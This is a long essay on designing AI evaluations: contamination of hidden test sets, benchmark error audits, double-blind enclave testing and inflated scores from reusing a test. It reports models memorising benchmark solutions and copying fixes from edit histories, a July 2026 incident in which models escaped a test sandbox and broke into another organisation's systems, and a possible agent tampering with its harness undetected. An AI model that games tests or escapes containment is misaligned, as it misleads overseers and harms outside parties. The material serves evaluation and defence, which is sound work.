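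A hidden set that closely matches the public one is also vulnerable to training on imitations of the public puzzles. A developer can have a model generate millions of puzzles in the public style, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. A model trained this way can do well on the hidden set without having seen any of it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a hint that models had trained on such material. While solving a puzzle given only as numbers, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours. This shows that the model was familiar with ARC-AGI data, but not how much that familiarity raised its score.

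The foundation therefore recommends making the private tasks unlike the public ones. The private score is then better evidence of general ability, but the two sets are no longer matched, so a model may score lower on the private tasks either because it memorised the public ones or because the private ones are harder. A designer who wants to measure both general ability and memorisation needs two hidden sets, one similar to the public tasks and one different.

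In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark of 1,865 programming tasks in three parts. The 731 public tasks come from open-source projects with licences that discourage use in commercial products, which the team hoped would keep the code out of training data. Another 858 tasks come from different projects of the same kind, and Scale AI, which made the benchmark, keeps them private so it can check for overfitting later. The remaining 276 use code that Scale AI bought from startups. It can't legally release this code, but it publishes the scores.

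Scores were much lower on the commercial tasks than on the public ones. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high setting, solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Contamination could explain them, but the two sets also come from different projects, and Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company code. Scores on the held-out tasks would be more informative, since those tasks resemble the public ones, but the paper doesn't report any.

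### What splitting costs in precision

Splitting a test into parts makes the score on each part less precise. At a pass rate of 50%, a test of 300 tasks has a standard error of √(0.25 / 300), or 2.9 percentage points. If the tasks are split into three sets of 100, the standard error for each set is 5 points. If the published score uses only the private set, the other 200 tasks add nothing to its precision.

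Comparisons between the sets are even less precise. The difference between scores on two sets of 100 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, so it has to reach about 14 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A developer could gain 10 points from memorised tasks, and the difference would probably not be significant.

Publishing a few examples, by contrast, barely reduces the precision of the private score. With 30 public tasks and 270 private ones, its standard error is 3.0 points instead of 2.9. Epoch AI has published 12 of the 338 very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath. Readers can study complete logs of the public problems to see how the test works, but a sample this small gives little evidence of how many mistakes the rest contain.

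Larger benchmarks allow meaningful comparisons between public and held-out scores. For SWE-bench Pro, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points by the simple formula, but the true figure is probably higher because the public tasks come from only 11 projects and the held-out tasks from 12.

### How errors come to light

Expert mathematicians had reviewed every FrontierMath problem by the time Epoch AI announced the benchmark in 2024. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a new edition on 12 June. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath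 Tier 4 (v2)*.

Some of the difference from 2024 may come from stronger AI reviewers, a looser definition of an error, or problems added since then. Most people outside Epoch couldn't have found the errors. The main exception was OpenAI, which funded the benchmark and has access to part of it.

The two big audits of coding benchmarks took a different approach because the tasks were public. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 older tasks and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%).

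In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task didn't mention. For example, the tests for one task from the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`. The description doesn't mention that name, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function a different one. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. One bug report in the mathematics library SymPy describes a single fault, but the tests also cover two others that the original programmer fixed at the same time. The remaining seven tasks had various other problems.

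A model that remembers the original repair can pass such tests anyway. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included a parameter called `edit_only`, which the tests required but the task did not, and correctly identified it as part of a later release of the software.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out anything they had memorized. All three reproduced the original repair or exact wording for some tasks. The published examples show that the models had been trained on some of the material, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many tasks this affected. The 31 suspicious passes would amount to 6.2 points on a test of 500 tasks, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

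OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27% of the public tasks). A separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% is between these two results.

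Besides strict tests and vague or misleading instructions, the reviewers found tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. This helps explain how frontier models reached an 80.3% pass rate. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lax tests, lucky guesses or memory.

The headline figures of 42%, 59.4% and 30% invite a ranking, but they are shares of different things.

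| Benchmark | Tasks in the set | Tasks picked for close review | Judged faulty | Share of those picked | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 350 | No subset reported | 147 | Not applicable | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 | 82 | 59% | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 731 | 286 | 200 to 249 | 70 to 87% | 27 to 34% |

SWE-bench Pro looks worse than SWE-bench Verified on both counts when their error rates use the same denominator, although the headline figures make Verified's error rate seem twice as high. Even with the same denominator, the comparison is unreliable, because OpenAI chose Verified tasks for review based on model failure and Pro tasks based on signs of a fault. Tasks with overly lax tests rarely appear among those a model fails, so the Verified audit would have missed most of them. Nobody reviewed the remaining tasks in either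 benchmark as closely. FrontierMath is even harder to compare with these benchmarks, because a faulty mathematics problem is a different kind of error from a faulty software test.

For the same reasons, the figures don't show that private benchmarks contain more errors than public ones. But publishing tasks does let outsiders check them. OpenAI could audit a benchmark made by another company, and anyone who doubts its verdict on the Pylint task can read that task. Such checks are useful because OpenAI had a stake in the outcome, since tests that reject correct work lower its models' scores. Outsiders could also look for other faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

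OpenAI reviewed only the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI built the other 1,134 tasks by much the same process, so they may well have faults similar to those OpenAI found, but outsiders have no way to check. Scale AI could invite independent reviewers under a confidentiality agreement that allows them to publish the error rate.

But public access alone isn't enough to expose a benchmark's faults. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months before OpenAI reported these faults, and its audit took at least 828 reviews by engineers. Benchmark makers should budget for audits whether or not they publish the tasks. AI reviewers are making audits cheaper, and they can also review secret tasks if the model runs somewhere secure.

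### What an evaluator should tell its readers

The Canadian AI Safety Institute has written advice for evaluators who must decide what to include in a report. The government department ISED published it as ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as a case for maximum transparency. At a minimum, evaluators should disclose:

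- the purpose of the test and the situations to which it applies
- what they measured and how
- the model or system, with its version and settings
- the limits of the result, including its statistical uncertainty
- any conflict of interest

The institute would withhold material that could help someone build a weapon, methods for breaking a model's safeguards, and test tasks that might end up in training data. An evaluator that keeps a data set secret should still explain how it made and checked the data, and perhaps offer invented examples.

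The advice calls this "selective disclosure", which can cause confusion because the phrase often means publishing only favourable results. The minimum list doesn't address that practice, so an evaluator could follow every point on it for one published test and never mention four others that came out worse. A sentence stating how many tests the evaluator ran, and how many are missing from the report, would make such omissions visible.

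The right amount of detail also depends on the reader. The institute distinguishes the general public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers of the tested system, who may need full findings to repair a weakness. Sharing full findings with developers is difficult in agent testing, because a full transcript reveals most of the task. A tester can share some tasks as examples of the weakness and withhold the rest to check whether the developer fixed it.

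The institute gives no figure for how much data to hold back and calls the question open. It thinks the share must be large, since developers can use any public data to generate similar training material. The ARC Prize Foundation's experience supports this, and suggests that the choice of hidden tasks matters as much as their number.

### Choosing by purpose

The table assumes that every tester publishes the items on the Canadian list if it publishes a score at all.

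| Purpose of the test | Publish | Withhold | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help researchers build better agents | All tasks, tests and logs | Nothing, or a small set for later checks | High scores soon become weak evidence of general skill |
| Rank released models | The design, the settings, a few full examples and the results of error audits | Most tasks and their solutions, until retirement | Independent reviewers and replacement tasks |
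| Detect memorised public tasks | One part of the set | A second part of equal difficulty | Each part is less precise, so small effects go unnoticed |
| Measure skill on unfamiliar work | Examples that explain the format | Tasks deliberately unlike the examples | A lower hidden score has several possible explanations |
| Find out whether a model has dangerous skills | The purpose, the general method and the conclusion | Tasks, attack methods and transcripts, except from vetted bodies | The public has to rely on those bodies |
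| Test on patient records or company code | How the owners collected and checked the data, with invented examples | The data themselves | Only people with legal access can find errors |
| Choose a product for one company | Nothing, unless the company advertises the result | Its own tasks and code | Nobody else can learn from the test or correct it |

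## Keeping hidden tasks away from the model's developer

Testing a commercial model on secret tasks sends the tasks to its developer's servers, and the developer has the most to gain from knowing them. The developer may also get the tasks before testing, through the people who wrote them or the material they came from.

### How a task gets into training data

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts the routes by the defence each one defeats. A private test set blocks only the most direct route, where the tasks themselves end up in the training data. The paper's example of a less direct route is a private clinical genomics test based on published case reports. Even if no question leaks, a large web crawl probably includes those reports, so a model trained on it can recall which gene goes with which disease without working it out.

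Coding benchmarks have the same weakness if their makers turn old bugs into tasks. Jain, writing for Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, points out in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that someone has already solved these problems. The fix is in the project's public history before the benchmark exists, so hiding the test script doesn't hide the answer. The startup code that Scale AI bought for SWE-bench Pro avoids this problem if the startups never published it.

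Task writers may also leak hidden tasks. A large benchmark needs many expert contributors, and some of them may also sell training tasks to AI companies. A contributor could reveal the substance of a benchmark task by selling a lightly altered version, without copying any files. MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes the safety benchmark AILuminate, has its suppliers sign non-disclosure terms and doesn't share the prompts widely even within its own working groups. The consortium can take legal action over a breach of these terms only if it detects the breach.

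Testers and users also publish tasks accidentally. *The benchmark leak* (tianpan.co, 2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes notebooks that reproduce a result and contain the whole test set, which other people copy and re-upload. Posts about a model's failures often quote the failed task. A tester can avoid most of this by not publishing transcripts from a hidden set.

None of these precautions helps once the test begins. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer receives prompts in plain text through its API, the connection customers use to send prompts to a model. A chatbot test sends each question once, but an agent harness usually resends much of the earlier work at each step. By the end, the developer's servers have received most of the task and a complete attempt at solving it.

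The tester normally keeps the test script, so the developer doesn't get the official answer. But the developer could have its own engineers or a stronger model solve the task, then train on that solution.

Trask and colleagues cite no case of a developer taking an outsider's test prompts from its logs and training on them. The confirmed leaks involve public benchmarks. The case for precautions is that training on logged prompts would benefit the developer and could happen by accident, and the tester would be unlikely to find out.

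### How much contamination raises a score

Outsiders rarely know how often a task appeared in a commercial model's training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues therefore trained their own models for *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) and controlled how often the test problems appeared in the training data. They used MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, totaling about 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

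The team mixed 0, 1, 3, 10, 32, 100, 316, 1,000 or 3,162 copies of this test set into ordinary web text. For each number of copies, they trained five models of different sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Every model got 20 tokens of training text per parameter.

With up to ten copies, scores stayed close to those of a clean model. They rose sharply at around 100 copies and reached the maximum at the highest copy counts. For the largest model, 100 copies make up about 2% of the training text.

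The gains disappeared when the team reworded the problems but kept the numbers, and also when it kept the wording but changed the numbers. The largest models solved at most 0.04% of either version, however many copies of the original problems they had trained on. They had memorised solutions and learned no mathematics that carried over. However, even the largest models tested were so small that they could solve almost no MATH problems without training on them first, so the experiment can't show how contamination combines with real skill.

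A single copy did have a clear effect on the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts each next token of the reference solution. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

Here *C* is the amount of computing used in training and *R* the number of copies. The second term shrinks as computing grows, so the loss approaches *E* but never falls below it. *E* was 3.594 for clean data and 0.0347 for 316 copies. Almost all the models that had trained on even one copy had a loss below 3.594. If the curve holds for any amount of computing, one leaked copy lowered the loss more than unlimited training on clean text would, but this is a bold extrapolation from five small models per curve.

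One copy can change the loss a lot but barely change the score, because the loss is an average over single tokens, while a correct answer needs the whole solution to be right. When memorisation is weak, the chance of reproducing a solution of *T* tokens falls roughly as e^(−*E*·*T*). With *E* at 0.05, the chance would be 37% for 20 tokens and less than 1% for 100.

Memorisation can still help an agent with long tasks, because it doesn't need to recite a whole solution. In OpenAI's Pylint example, the missing piece was a single function name, and short details like this are the easiest to remember.

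Memorised solutions were also fragile. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of 40, to the level of clean models. Further training on MATH's separate practice problems lowered lightly contaminated models' test loss but raised it for models trained on more than ten copies, probably because the extra training erased some of what they had memorised. A score that drops after extra training that should help can therefore be a sign of contamination.

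(The experiment turned up a fault in a shared framework as well. A popular evaluation library, EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, had been accepting only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions as correct. The team worked with the library's developers to repair it.)

Commercial models train on far more text, so a leaked test makes up a smaller share of their data. *The Contamination Paradox* attributes memorisation to the model's capacity and to how much memorising the test would reduce its training loss, which depends on that share. To make up 2% of ten trillion tokens, MATH would have to appear more than 140,000 times. Larger models gain more from the same number of copies, so the number that would cause a problem is probably lower, but a few copies in a large web crawl may have little effect.

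Dilution offers less protection in the later stages of training, which use much smaller data sets. In these stages, a developer may have a model attempt the same task many times, with a reward for each success. Agent tasks recovered from server logs would be most useful in these later stages, which the MATH experiment did not test.

### Signs of leakage in current models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for leaked test content in recent models. One check uses Terminal-Bench 4.0, which hides its test scripts from the agent while it works. The music-harmony task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers got the model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the instructions, its list included all four ranges that the test script checks.

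Vocal ranges are in many music textbooks, so this example could be an educated guess. Guessing less easily explains the difference between Kimi K3.1 Pro and its predecessor, Kimi K3. During normal work, an automatic judge found that Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned at least one unstated test rule on 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 on 1 of 63. When the researchers wrote the beginning of each model's reasoning so that it would list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 34 of 66 tasks and Kimi K3 on 6 of 66. An earlier audit had found Kimi K3.1 Pro following an old rule after the auditors changed the task to contradict it.

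A second check covers four base models, which have been trained on general text but not trained further to act as assistants. The researchers gave each one a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next test questions in order, with the correct answers and, in one case, the original typing error. It reproduced 96% of the tasks in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with their reference solutions, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

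The researchers then marked every reproduced item as wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average on 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last of the four, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The new averages don't estimate ability, because a model may be able to solve problems it has also memorised. ERNIE's HumanEval score, for example, fell from 100% to under 4%, which surely understates its ability. The method also misses anything a model memorised but did not recite, so a low count of reproduced items doesn't prove that the training data contained no test items.

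### Defences and their limits

A benchmark maker can put a marker string, a unique sequence of characters, in every file so that developers can find and remove those files from their training data. BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, used one. According to the blog tianpan.co, most software that removes duplicates from training data doesn't look for these strings, though a blog is a weak source for such a general claim. Even a filter that checks for markers misses a task that someone has quoted without its marker. A tester could put a marker in the prompts of a secret test so that the developer can delete them from its logs, but the marker would also reveal to the model that it is taking a test.

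Developers can search their training data for benchmark tasks. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes such a search for two of NVIDIA's models. A language model compared training samples with benchmark questions and looked for copies, paraphrases, problems whose solution gives away the benchmark's answer, and problems that need the same method. The matches were concentrated in a few benchmarks, and eight others, mostly recent tests of agents or expert knowledge, had none.

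Such a search can catch rewordings that filters based on exact word matches miss. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) study this problem, which they call soft contamination. But a developer can search only for tasks it has. A tester that wanted its secret tasks checked would have to hand them over or supply hashes, which match only exact copies.

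A model also can't have trained on a task that didn't exist when its training ended. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites work arguing that building tests after a model's training ends is the only lasting solution. But the protection lasts only until the next model. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) warns that a benchmark may become partly contaminated within a few months of its creation. The study used questions that their maker had kept off the public web, and compared models with different training dates to look for leaks. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because later models also tend to be better.

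A recently written task can still contain old material. The genomics questions would draw on old case reports even if someone wrote them tomorrow, and a new puzzle can follow a pattern that the model was trained on thousands of times. The tester also has to trust the developer's stated training date, which may not cover every later update.

Tasks written from scratch have no previously published solutions. DeepSWE, a coding benchmark from the company Datacurve, has 113 original tasks based on 91 open-source projects. Datacurve never contributed its solutions to those projects, according to Epoch AI, and the agents work without internet access. This protected the tasks until their release, but models seem to have adapted to them since.

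MaxxBench, a later test, changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports one version of this comparison, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops are consistent with overfitting to the published tasks, but the altered tasks may also be harder.

Testers who have to use a developer's servers usually rely on a promise that it won't store or train on their prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that no-logging arrangements and strict contracts have long kept outside prompts confidential. They write for Google DeepMind, which has an interest in that being true. Trask and colleagues, many of them also at Google, warn that such arrangements depend on trust and could still let prompts enter training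 by accident. A no-retention mode can also change the test, as when OpenAI's disabled the model's tools in Land's official ARC-AGI-2 run.

The remaining option is to look for traces of memorisation in the model afterwards. *DVBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that verify chip designs, blanked out two passages in each of 60 task descriptions and asked four models to restore the exact text. The models rarely succeeded in the 480 attempts, and the paper takes this as evidence that the risk is low. The result suggests that the models had not memorised the descriptions, but a model may remember a task's solution without remembering its wording.

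Other tests check whether a model predicts a text suspiciously well. Schaeffer and colleagues mention earlier work in which strong versions of this method levelled off at a score of about 0.69. This means that, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the method would identify the training text about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too unreliable to prove that a developer trained on a particular task, although combining weak signals from many tasks may give stronger evidence.

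These tests often need the probability that the model gives to each token, which many commercial services don't provide. Angulo and colleagues conclude that the honest entry for direct contamination of a closed model is often "unknown". Testing whether a model has seen a secret task also sends the task, or most of it, to the developer's servers again.

### How a double-blind evaluation works

If a model's weights (its trained parameters) are public, the tester can avoid all this by running the model on its own machines. Developers of commercial models rarely allow that, because the weights are valuable and could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Trask and colleagues know of no outside tester that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that a benchmark could be kept secret.

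They propose putting the model and the test together in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The evaluation is double-blind in the sense that the developer can't see the prompts and the tester can't see the weights. It has six steps:

1. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory. It creates a new key each time the enclave starts and destroys the key when it stops, and no software can read the key. An employee of the cloud company who examined the memory would find only scrambled data.
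2. The chip signs a measurement of the software. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the application, the layer before it calculates its hash. The chip signs the hashes with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer's certificate lets anyone confirm that the signature comes from a genuine chip.
3. Outsiders rebuild the software from its public source code. A matching hash alone doesn't show what the program does. With a reproducible build, everyone who compiles the source code gets the same file, bit for bit, and therefore the same hash. A single honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution.
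4. The developer and the tester each verify the signed report. They check the signature, compare the hashes with the ones they expect, and make sure that the report contains a random number they have just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. They send nothing confidential until everything matches.
5. Each side approves the other's code. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the tester uploads the prompts and the evaluation code. Either side may black out secret parts of its code if a program confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Nothing runs until both sides agree.
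6. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to the recipients chosen beforehand. In the general design, the tester gets only aggregate scores. The enclave then shuts down.

The first four steps protect both parties from the cloud company, and the fifth protects them from each other. Encryption alone wouldn't stop the developer's code from copying the prompts and sending them to the developer.

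Users still have to trust the chip manufacturer, which could misuse its keys or have them stolen. They also have to trust it for the lowest layers of software, which are closed and can't be rebuilt by outsiders. A security flaw in any layer could also leak data. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantees. This argument is reasonable as long as the software has no flaws and the cloud company has no stake in the test.

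### The 2026 pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such evaluation of a commercial model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old member of the Gemini family. It ran in Google's cloud, on a machine with one NVIDIA H100 (a processor widely used for AI) and an Intel chip that encrypted the main memory.

AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent auditing of AI, ran the first test with prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which MLCommons had never shown to any model. The prompts were meant to elicit harmful answers on subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a second test with its own secret prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

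The uploads and approvals went through PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google saw neither the prompts nor the replies, and that neither tester saw the weights. A 2024 rehearsal with Anthropic and the UK institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology data set, so it had no real secrets to protect. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that in August 2026 Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a service for testing medical models on patient data in the same kind of protected environment.

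The pilot departed from the general design in several ways. Google's software for running Gemini includes proprietary functions, and replacing them with open ones would have been too much work. AVERI therefore knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code that handled its prompts and that the approved list didn't cover all of that code.

The third and fourth steps were also incomplete. Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they can't build an identical copy, because the build needs Google's private signing keys. Google's services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. AVERI therefore relied on Google, whose model it was testing, to confirm that Google's own cloud was running the right software.

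Despite these gaps, the arrangement made it much less likely that prompts would accidentally end up in an ordinary log and then in a training set. It offers weaker protection against a developer determined to cheat, who could hide a leak in the uninspected code. An independent verification service and a model server built from open components would fix most of this weakness.

AVERI staff decrypted and graded the model's replies, so they saw more than aggregate scores. That was probably sensible, since people can catch grading mistakes that don't show up in an average. But Google couldn't see the replies, so it couldn't challenge a grade or study a failure unless AVERI shared examples.

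The technical report gives no scores, and everything known about the pilot comes from its participants. Of the report's 30 authors, 15 list Google as an affiliation, and the rest belong to the other organisations involved. OpenMined also names Google among its early funders. None of this makes the account wrong, and the report openly describes the technical gaps, but a security audit by people not involved in the project would be stronger evidence.

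Even a flawless enclave would show only that the developer hadn't seen the prompts through the test. The prompts could still be a poor guide to how the model behaves with real users, and the graders could still apply a bad rule. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that many repairs that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests fell short of the standard set by maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Hiding the tasks would not have fixed this. The makers of a secret test still need a similar study of their own tasks, and they can publish its results without publishing the tasks.

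### What an agent test would need

The prompts in the pilot called for written replies. An agent also needs somewhere to work, and there are two obvious places for it.

The tester could keep the containers on its own machines and put only the model in an enclave. The agent harness would send each request to the model through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, so the developer wouldn't see the instruction, the files or the commands. The tester would still have the full transcript. This is probably the easier way to start. But the enclave would have to answer thousands of requests over hours or days, and the developer would want assurance that nobody could extract the weights by hiding them in the replies.

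The other option is to put the containers in the enclave too. This makes sense if the tester is also working with someone else's secrets, such as patient records or company code. But an agent writes new programs as it works, so the two sides can't approve all the code in advance. They would have to approve the container instead and check that nothing the agent runs in it can reach the outside.

The container would then have to withstand the agent itself. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models escaped from the sandbox of a cybersecurity test and broke into another organisation's systems. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could help, because if a model tampered with its harness or sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But the chip measures software as it loads. They also warn that an administrator with a way in could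 change the code after the enclave has issued its signed hash, and presumably an agent could do the same. Detecting such a change would require repeated measurement or a separate monitor during the test.

Internet access is harder to reconcile with secrecy. A search query can reveal what a task is about, and an agent can paste a whole error message or file into one. If Google's model used Google's search engine, Google would receive part of the task in the search queries. The tester could instead provide saved copies of the relevant web pages, or imitations of the services the task needs. Both keep the task secret but make the test less realistic. If a task needs the live web, the tester could use a filter to block suspicious requests, but should still assume that some information will get out.

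Large models won't fit on one H100, so Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of machines with encrypted connections between them. Google Cloud (2026) says it has built a confidential platform for Apple's AI services with help from Intel and NVIDIA, so large companies are already investing in the underlying technology. But that platform protects Apple users' data, and a test in which the developer and tester keep secrets from each other also needs the code approvals.

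The slowdown from encryption could affect scores. According to the technical report, encryption takes less than 5% of computing time, a figure from an NVIDIA article on single machines. A 5% slowdown would rarely matter to an agent with hours to spare, but agents working close to a time limit would fail a few more tasks, and a cluster might slow down more. A tester can measure the effect by running some public tasks both inside and outside the enclave.

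The two sides would also have to agree on what leaves the enclave. A tester needs transcripts to check that the agent passed the tasks legitimately, but a developer may want to hide the model's private reasoning or the instructions in its harness. They could agree to give the tester the commands and outputs and withhold the reasoning, but the reasoning is sometimes the only evidence that an agent recalled an answer rather than solving the task.

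Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle to double-blind tests than computing costs. Testing agents would add to the legal and review work, since developers often change their harnesses and the tester would have to approve each new version. An open harness such as Terminus-2 would avoid much of this work because both sides could inspect it once and reuse it.

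## Using the same hidden test many times

Even a test that runs in a secure enclave has to release a score, and a developer can learn from scores. Suppose a developer sends two versions of an agent to a hidden test, learns that they solved 48% and 53% of the tasks, and keeps the better one. The developer's choice depends on the hidden tasks even though it has seen none of them. After dozens of such choices, the score may be a poor guide to how the agent would do on similar tasks.

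Reusing a hidden test can distort scores in two ways. If a developer tests many finished versions and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck. Adaptive reuse, in which the developer uses each score to decide what to change next, gradually fits the agent to the test. It can distort a score far more than picking the best of many versions, and it is harder to correct afterwards.

### The best of 27 scores

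A developer might test 27 equally good variants of an agent once each on 100 tasks. If each variant would solve 50% of an endless supply of similar tasks, the standard error of each score is 5 percentage points. A single variant has about a 3% chance of scoring 60% or more, but there is about a 54% chance that at least one of the 27 will.

The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The best variant's score therefore averages 50 + 2.0 × 5 = 60%. This score would be 10 points too high even if the developer reported it from a complete and correctly graded run.

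The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. Variants of one model tend to fail the same tasks, and an easy draw of tasks lifts all their scores together. Each variant's error then has a part that it shares with the others and a part of its own. The shared part averages zero and can't affect which variant wins, so only the variant's own part inflates the best score. If the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the excess is

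excess = *c* × SE × √(1 − *ρ*)

where *c* is the average position of the highest score, 2.0 for 27 variants. At a correlation of 0.75 the square root is 0.5, and the excess falls from 10 points to 5.

| Variants tested | *c* | Excess, 100 tasks, independent errors | Excess, 100 tasks, correlation 0.75 | Excess, 500 tasks, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 points | 2.9 points | 2.6 points |
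| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points | 3.8 points | 3.4 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10.0 points | 5.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 points | 6.3 points | 5.6 points |

Most of the damage comes from the first few variants. Going from 27 to 100 variants adds only 2.5 points on a test of 100 tasks.

Retesting the winner on 100 fresh tasks removes the excess. Its new score averages 50%, with the usual standard error of 5 points, because the earlier luck doesn't carry over. Rerunning it on the old tasks would take less work but remove less of the excess, since a variant that happened to suit those tasks would do well on them again.

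Picking the highest-scoring variant is still sensible, since real variants differ in quality. Suppose their true pass rates have a standard deviation of 3 points. With a standard error of 5 points, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 5²), or 5.8 points, and the highest of 27 scores is on average 11.7 points above the group's mean. About 3.1 of those points are real, and the other 8.6 are luck. The developer has probably found a better agent than average, but it shouldn't quote the score it used to choose that agent.

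### When scores guide the next change

Suppose the developer makes 20 changes to a single agent, one after another. None of them affects the agent's general skill at similar tasks, but each flips a few results among the 100 test tasks, so the score moves up or down by about 2 points. The developer keeps the changes that raise the score and undoes the rest. On average, each attempt then adds 0.8 points, and 20 attempts add 16. Picking the best of 20 separate variants whose scores vary by the same amount would add only 3.7 points.

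This example assumes that the changes don't interfere with each other and that the agent gets the same tasks right every time. With a less consistent agent, the developer would keep some of the wrong changes and gain less.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a competitor could deliberately exploit the leaderboard in competitions such as those on Kaggle, a website where teams predict hidden answers and see their scores. The competitor submits random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. On average, the kept lists match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 100 random lists would be enough to score about 70% on 100 questions, without any knowledge of the subject.

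Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 hidden answers, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The leaderboard showed a strong improvement, but the final list of answers did no better than guessing on the other 8,000. In theory, the attack still works when rounding shifts each score by up to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of questions. For a test of 100 questions, that is 10 percentage points, so rounding scores to the nearest point or two offers little protection.

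The attack is a worst case because an agent's developer can only change the agent and see the result, not submit a list of passes. Ordinary development will usually do less damage.

### Releasing less information

A tester can limit adaptive reuse by giving less informative answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a reusable holdout, a hidden data set that analysts can query only through a program. Applied to an agent test with both public and hidden tasks, it would work like this:

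1. The developer submits a variant, and the program computes its pass rate on both sets.
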